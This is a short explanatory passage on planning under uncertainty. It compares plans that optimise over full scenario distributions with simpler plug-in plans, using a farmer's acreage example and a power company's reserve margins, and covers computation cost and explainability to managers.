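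Evaluating a given decision takes much less computation than finding the best one, because the planner can handle each scenario separately. A company that can't solve the full problem every day can still compare the plug-in plan with a few alternatives, such as the same plan with more reserve or one more generator running. If the scenarios are reliable, the best plan in that comparison will have an expected cost no higher than the plug-in plan's. The company can also solve the full problem occasionally and use the results to choose a fixed margin for daily use.

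Full-distribution plans are also harder to explain. The farmer's plan of 170, 80 and 250 acres isn't the best plan for a good, average or bad year, so no single weather forecast would justify it. A manager who reviews it after an average year will see that the plug-in plan would have earned $9,250 more. Before planting, the planner can show the manager the results in every scenario, as in the farmer's table, and agree with the manager to judge the method over many years. If the expected gain is only 1%, as it is for the farmer, a company may reasonably prefer the plan that its staff can check by hand.
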